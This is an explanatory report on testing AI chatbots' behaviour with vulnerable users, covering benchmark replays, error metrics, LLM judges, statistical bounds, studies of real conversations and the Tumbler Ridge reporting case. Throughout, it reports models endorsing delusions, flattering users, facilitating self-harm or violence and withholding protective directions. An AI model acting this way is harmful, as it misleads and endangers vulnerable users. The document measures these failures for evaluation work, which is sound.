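The simplest tests are lists of separate questions. In 2025, a study led by RAND, an American research institute, compared language models with expert clinicians using 30 questions about suicide. Such a list can help show whether a model recognises how risky a question is, but not how hard it pushes someone towards an act after weeks of conversation. Judd and colleagues group the study with work based on narrow guidelines that may not apply outside supervised clinical settings.

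DelusionEval tests models by replaying longer conversations. For each user message, the researchers gave the model the original transcript up to that point and had it write the next reply. They graded this reply and then discarded it, so the transcript for the next trial contained the original chatbot's reply instead. Every model therefore faced the same conversations.

Replies got worse as the conversation history got longer. With the standard histories, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies in the relevant conversations. The figure rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations. Even after the researchers allowed for bad replies already in the transcript, which a model may imitate, each extra 100 messages lowered the share of replies that discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points and raised the share with delusional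 content by about the same amount.

Judd and colleagues found a different change over seven turns when they tested OLMo-2-32b, a fairly small open model released in April 2025. Therapists graded 829 of its replies, and only 14% invited the user to keep talking about the problem. When the user disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of such an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh, while the model became more likely to name the risk. A user who had told nobody else might well feel that the assistant had understood and wanted to end the conversation.

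These rates may not apply to other models, and the researchers used only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors. The decline is still worth testing for, because a single-message test can't detect it.

Replaying a conversation also has a weakness, because the model being tested might never have got into that conversation, and the user's next message answers a reply the model didn't write. To learn whether an assistant starts or ends a spiral, a tester can have a second language model play the user and hesitate, object or comply in response to the assistant. Simulated users may differ from real ones in important ways, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

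The developer should also test the finished product, not only the model inside it. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies in DelusionEval's conversation histories, and 86.2% of the original replies in the relevant conversations had delusional content. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on those histories, 50.3% of its new replies did. Some of this drop is expected, because the researchers had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt tends to be less extreme. But the replay also lacked the original system prompts and any memory of other conversations, and those may have made the real product behave worse.

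### Two kinds of error

An assistant can fail by giving a harmful instruction or by not giving a protective one, and a single pass-or-fail score doesn't show which happened. These are invented replies to the user who has stopped taking lithium and has hardly slept.

| Reply | Harmful directive given? | Protective directive withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ring your prescriber today." | No | No |
| "Stopping suddenly raises the risk of mania." | No | Yes |
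| "Throw the tablets away, then ring your prescriber today." | Yes | No |
| "Stay off it." | Yes | Yes |

The two errors need different denominators:

harmful-directive rate = conversations with at least one forbidden directive / all test conversations

withholding rate = conversations where a required directive didn't come in time / conversations that required one

Testers need to define "in time", such as within two replies of the first clear sign of danger. They also need a separate count of needless emergency directives, such as telling someone with a headache to call an ambulance. Without that count, a developer could improve the withholding rate by making the assistant give emergency directives constantly.

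DelusionEval comes closer to these measures than most tests do because it counts both replies that facilitate harm and replies that discourage it. The table shows results for the newest model it tested from each of four American companies, along with a small Chinese model, Qwen3.5-9B, for contrast. All four American companies have since released newer models. The figures are percentages of replies, and each column draws on different conversations.

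| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated violence | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 20.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 19.1 | 28.0 |

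Qwen3.5-9B never facilitated self-harm and endorsed fewer delusions than Claude Opus 4.7, but it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of its replies. A developer who looked only at the harmful replies in the first three columns would rate it among the safest of these models, and could choose it even though it rarely discourages a suicidal user from self-harm.

The last two columns probably make every model look worse than it is. The grader judged each reply separately, so if an assistant had told the user to call for help and then wrote "Has she picked up yet?", the second reply might not count as discouraging anything. The withholding rate should therefore count conversations rather than individual replies.

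Developers have to rerun the test on every release, because a newer or larger model won't necessarily do better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo did, and Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged self-harm less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Making GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering produced no clear improvement in any category.

### What existing tests leave out

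None of these tests measures how forcefully an assistant directs the user. DelusionEval uses the same broad codes as the earlier study of chat logs, so we can't tell how many of the 6.0% of replies in which Claude Opus 4.7 facilitated violence gave orders. Two of the five codes that Judd and colleagues used concern protective directives. One records whether the reply encourages the user to reach out for support, and the other records whether it names a specific service. OLMo-2-32b nearly always encouraged the user to reach out, and it named a specific service 41% of the time. But "You might find it helpful to talk to someone" and "Ring this number now" would both satisfy the first code.

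Other tests mainly measure tone and caution. Ceron and colleagues checked whether three models gave guidance without suitable disclaimers or referrals to a professional, a failing they call encouraging overreliance. The models did so in 7.3% of replies to factual questions and 21.3% of replies to questions that called for judgment or advice. An order to stop a medicine could pass this check if it included "but consult a doctor".

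Tabassum and colleagues' study of technology used for abuse tests content more directly, because its raters looked for advice that would be dangerous to follow. They found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the chatbot replies they checked by hand, compared with 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit threads. The comparison is useful because users who get no answer from an assistant will often search the web instead. HopeChat, a chatbot built to support survivors, did worse than the general assistants on several measures, so developers should test specialised products too.

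To measure force as well, a developer can have graders answer the five sorting questions for each reply. The graders also record the act, who proposed it, how hard the reply pushes and whether the act leads towards safety. A short program can then look up each answer in the decision table and count the errors. If the developer changes a rule, nobody has to grade the replies again.

### Clinicians and an LLM judge

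Clinicians should decide what each scenario requires before anyone sees the assistant's replies. Otherwise they may read a fluent reply and decide that a list of options was enough. At least two clinicians should then independently grade the same sample of replies. In the study by Judd and colleagues, only the therapist who wrote each prompt graded the reply to it, so nobody could check how often two therapists would have agreed.

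An LLM judge can grade the rest. Running Claude Opus 4.7 through DelusionEval cost about $225, including $37 for the judge. Clinicians' time is the main expense, so a developer should use it where the judge is least reliable.

Ceron and colleagues describe how they checked theirs. Two of the researchers labelled 222 pairs of questions and replies, and their kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.79 after they discussed their disagreements. The best judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.75. In other words, 87% of the failures it flagged were real, and it caught 75% of the real failures. A tester can use both figures to correct the result:

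estimated true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

The judge flagged an average of 9.3% of replies as unsafe for vulnerable people. The corrected figure is 9.3% × 0.87 / 0.75, or about 10.8%.

This correction is less accurate than it looks. The researchers seem to have refined their grading instructions and chosen the best judge on the same 222 pairs, which would overstate the judge's accuracy. A team should set aside some human labels until it has finished adjusting the instructions. Precision also falls when failures are rare, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flags. In the earlier study of delusional chat logs, most of the self-harm flags that people checked were false alarms. For rare and serious failures, clinicians should read every flagged reply and a random sample of the others.

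It is also better to use models from more than one company to grade replies. GPT-5.1 graded every model in DelusionEval, including OpenAI's own, and may have been more lenient towards replies that resembled its own style. The researchers, who had funding from OpenAI and Google, report that a Gemini judge matched human labels about as well, but not whether it would have ranked the models in the same order.

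### What zero failures prove

Suppose an assistant gives no harmful directives in 3,000 independent test conversations. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of getting through n conversations without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When a test of n conversations finds no failures, testers usually set the upper limit on the failure rate, p, at the value that would give such a result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 conversations.

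Even a low failure rate can mean many failures when an assistant is widely used. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If 1 in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, as they found for Claude, that makes about 333,000 such conversations a day. If the test can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 among them, there could be about 333 failures a day, though there could also be none.

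| Clean test conversations | Failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 333 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but replies in the same conversation are not. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 150 conversations with 20 replies each. A common adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ measures how alike those replies are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 6.7 and the 3,000 replies count as about 450 independent ones. The limit then rises to about 1 in 150, or more than 2,200 possible failures a day.

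It also assumes that the judge catches every failure. A judge with a recall of 0.75 would miss a quarter of them, so finding no failures in 3,000 independent conversations would be equivalent to finding none in 2,250 with a perfect judge, and the limit would rise to 444 failures a day.

The zero results for self-harm in DelusionEval are much weaker evidence than these. Each comes from roughly 200 replies in 21 conversation histories from five people. Even if the replies were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 1.5%.

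Comparing two versions of an assistant takes even larger samples. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 conversations and the new one once in 2,000. By the standard formula, a tester would need about 47,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Most teams can run that many automatically but can't have clinicians read them all.

Because of these numbers, a developer needs two kinds of test. One uses the hardest scenarios to find failures to fix, but its failure rate doesn't indicate how often real users will see a failure. The other estimates that frequency from a random sample of realistic conversations. The estimate holds only for the kinds of conversation in the sample, so a million English conversations without a failure are little evidence of how the assistant treats a suicidal user who writes in Bengali.

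### Measuring real conversations

After release, real conversations provide data that tests can't. The largest published study of this kind, by Sharma and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on four-level scales. Three of these measure how far a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The lowest level, "none", is for conversations in which the assistant is accurate and the user stays in charge.

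| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Flatters the user or lets a small error pass | Supports a questionable belief | Confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgments | User sometimes asks for the assistant's opinion | User regularly asks it what is right or wrong | User leaves moral judgment to it |
| Actions | User asks for direction on minor decisions | User regularly hands over some important decisions | User hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

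Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.018% of conversations, the user seemed to have acted on the assistant's judgment against their own values. Typically, they sent a message the assistant had drafted and then regretted it. In 0.048%, the user had apparently adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it by moving house or confronting a supposed conspirator. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 18,000 and 48,000 cases daily.

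Neither figure measures how often users obeyed the assistant. The 0.018% excludes people who obeyed and were pleased with the result, and people who obeyed and never came back, including anyone who died. The researchers examined conversations one at a time, so they also missed users who returned the next day and expressed regret in a new chat. They think both rates are probably lower bounds. The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

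A company should choose which conversations to sample based on where the risk is. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, so a reviewer who read a random sample would spend much of their time on code.

Ratings can also reveal changes over time, though not their causes. Among conversations that users rated thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the kinds of people who submit ratings may also have changed. To separate these explanations, a company could have the new model answer a fixed set of old conversations and grade its replies with an unchanged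 judge.

The study covers only Claude, and other assistants have different users. OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT that count people instead of conversations. According to Platformer, in a given week in October 2025, 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, and 0.15% seemed to have an unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

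OpenAI published these figures along with an update to ChatGPT. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of test replies that met the standards rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide. By those scores, failures fell by 89% and 61%, both outside the range of 65% to 80%, which presumably comes from a different set of conversations.

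The improvement on psychosis is large, but OpenAI set the standards, ran the test and reported the score. A score of 91% also doesn't show whether the other 9% of replies left out a helpline or encouraged the user to die. If each of the 1.2 million people who expressed suicidal intent received one relevant reply, a 9% failure rate would mean 108,000 poor replies a week. The real number could be lower if the test used unusually hard conversations, or higher because most people receive more than one reply. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing separate rates for replies that leave out a helpline and replies that encourage suicide.

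### When to alert someone

To help a user who is in danger now, a company has to look at that person's conversation rather than at statistics, and sometimes it has to tell somebody else about the danger.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but the company didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, allegedly killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself, as Carrier Management (2026) reported.

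Accounts of the decision differ. McHugh writes that about a dozen employees suggested reporting the user because they thought the threat was credible, and that the company's leaders declined. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, writes that about a dozen staff reviewed the posts but doesn't say how many wanted to call the police. Lawsuits filed since then allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn police, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

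In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account.

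The old threshold failed largely because it required harm to be "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was about to happen. A crisis counsellor deciding whether to send an ambulance needs to know whether the caller will act tonight. But police can investigate a threat that has no date, check whether the person has access to guns and speak to the family. A credible threat of serious harm to others should be enough for a referral, and how soon it might happen should determine how fast the company acts.

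Banning the account did little to reduce the danger. It would also have stopped OpenAI from seeing what the user wrote next, but she had a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. A ban may be the right response to someone who is looking for methods, but the company should also ask who else needs to know.

No law obliged OpenAI to report her. Van Dort explains that the US Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't require a company to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Canadian law is similar. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require large platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a serious threat to life. After meeting OpenAI, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued that a company's own review is not enough when the public is at risk,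 according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

The case for reporting more users to the police is strongest in hindsight, when everyone knows which user was dangerous. Reviewers have to decide without knowing that. In a made-up example, 90 of an assistant's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack. An automated system catches 81 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 90,000 people. If reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent people flagged and none of the dangerous ones, the police receive 981 names, and 900 of them belong to people who had no plan to hurt anyone, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

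Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do. A phone call to a teenager's parents is a modest burden. Sending armed officers to the door of someone with psychosis could get that person killed, and OpenAI itself has mentioned the risk of needless police visits. Reviewers would also have to read 90,000 private conversations a week, which could stop suicidal users who are no danger to anyone else from confiding in the assistant.

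Van Dort proposes sending reports to an independent tipline, modelled on the one American companies must use for child abuse material. Experts there would decide which cases go to the police. This would take the decision away from a company that may worry about its reputation, and the experts would see threats from many platforms. The tipline would also hold many private conversations about violence, most of them from innocent people, so a law creating it should limit how long it can keep those conversations.

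Neither more monitoring nor more reporting guarantees that police will prevent an attack. McHugh doubts that closer monitoring would, and nobody can know what officers would have found in Tumbler Ridge in June 2025. But a report would at least have given police a chance to investigate.

Suicidal users need a different rule because the user is the person at risk and can often take part in the decision. Like crisis lines, the company should start with the least intrusive step that could work. The assistant should first tell the user what to do to stay safe. If that isn't enough, the company should reach a contact the user has chosen or hand the conversation over to a counsellor. Sending emergency services without consent should be the last resort, and it requires the user's location, which the company often doesn't know.

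For both kinds of danger, the company should establish in advance who decides whether to report a user and how quickly they must decide. Clinicians and people trained to assess threats should make the decision, and executives responsible for the company's image should have no veto. If a reviewer recommends a report and someone overrules it, the company should record the reason and have an outsider examine a sample of such cases. It should also publish how many users it reported and how many reports proved unnecessary. Outsiders need those figures to judge whether its threshold for reporting is too high or too low.
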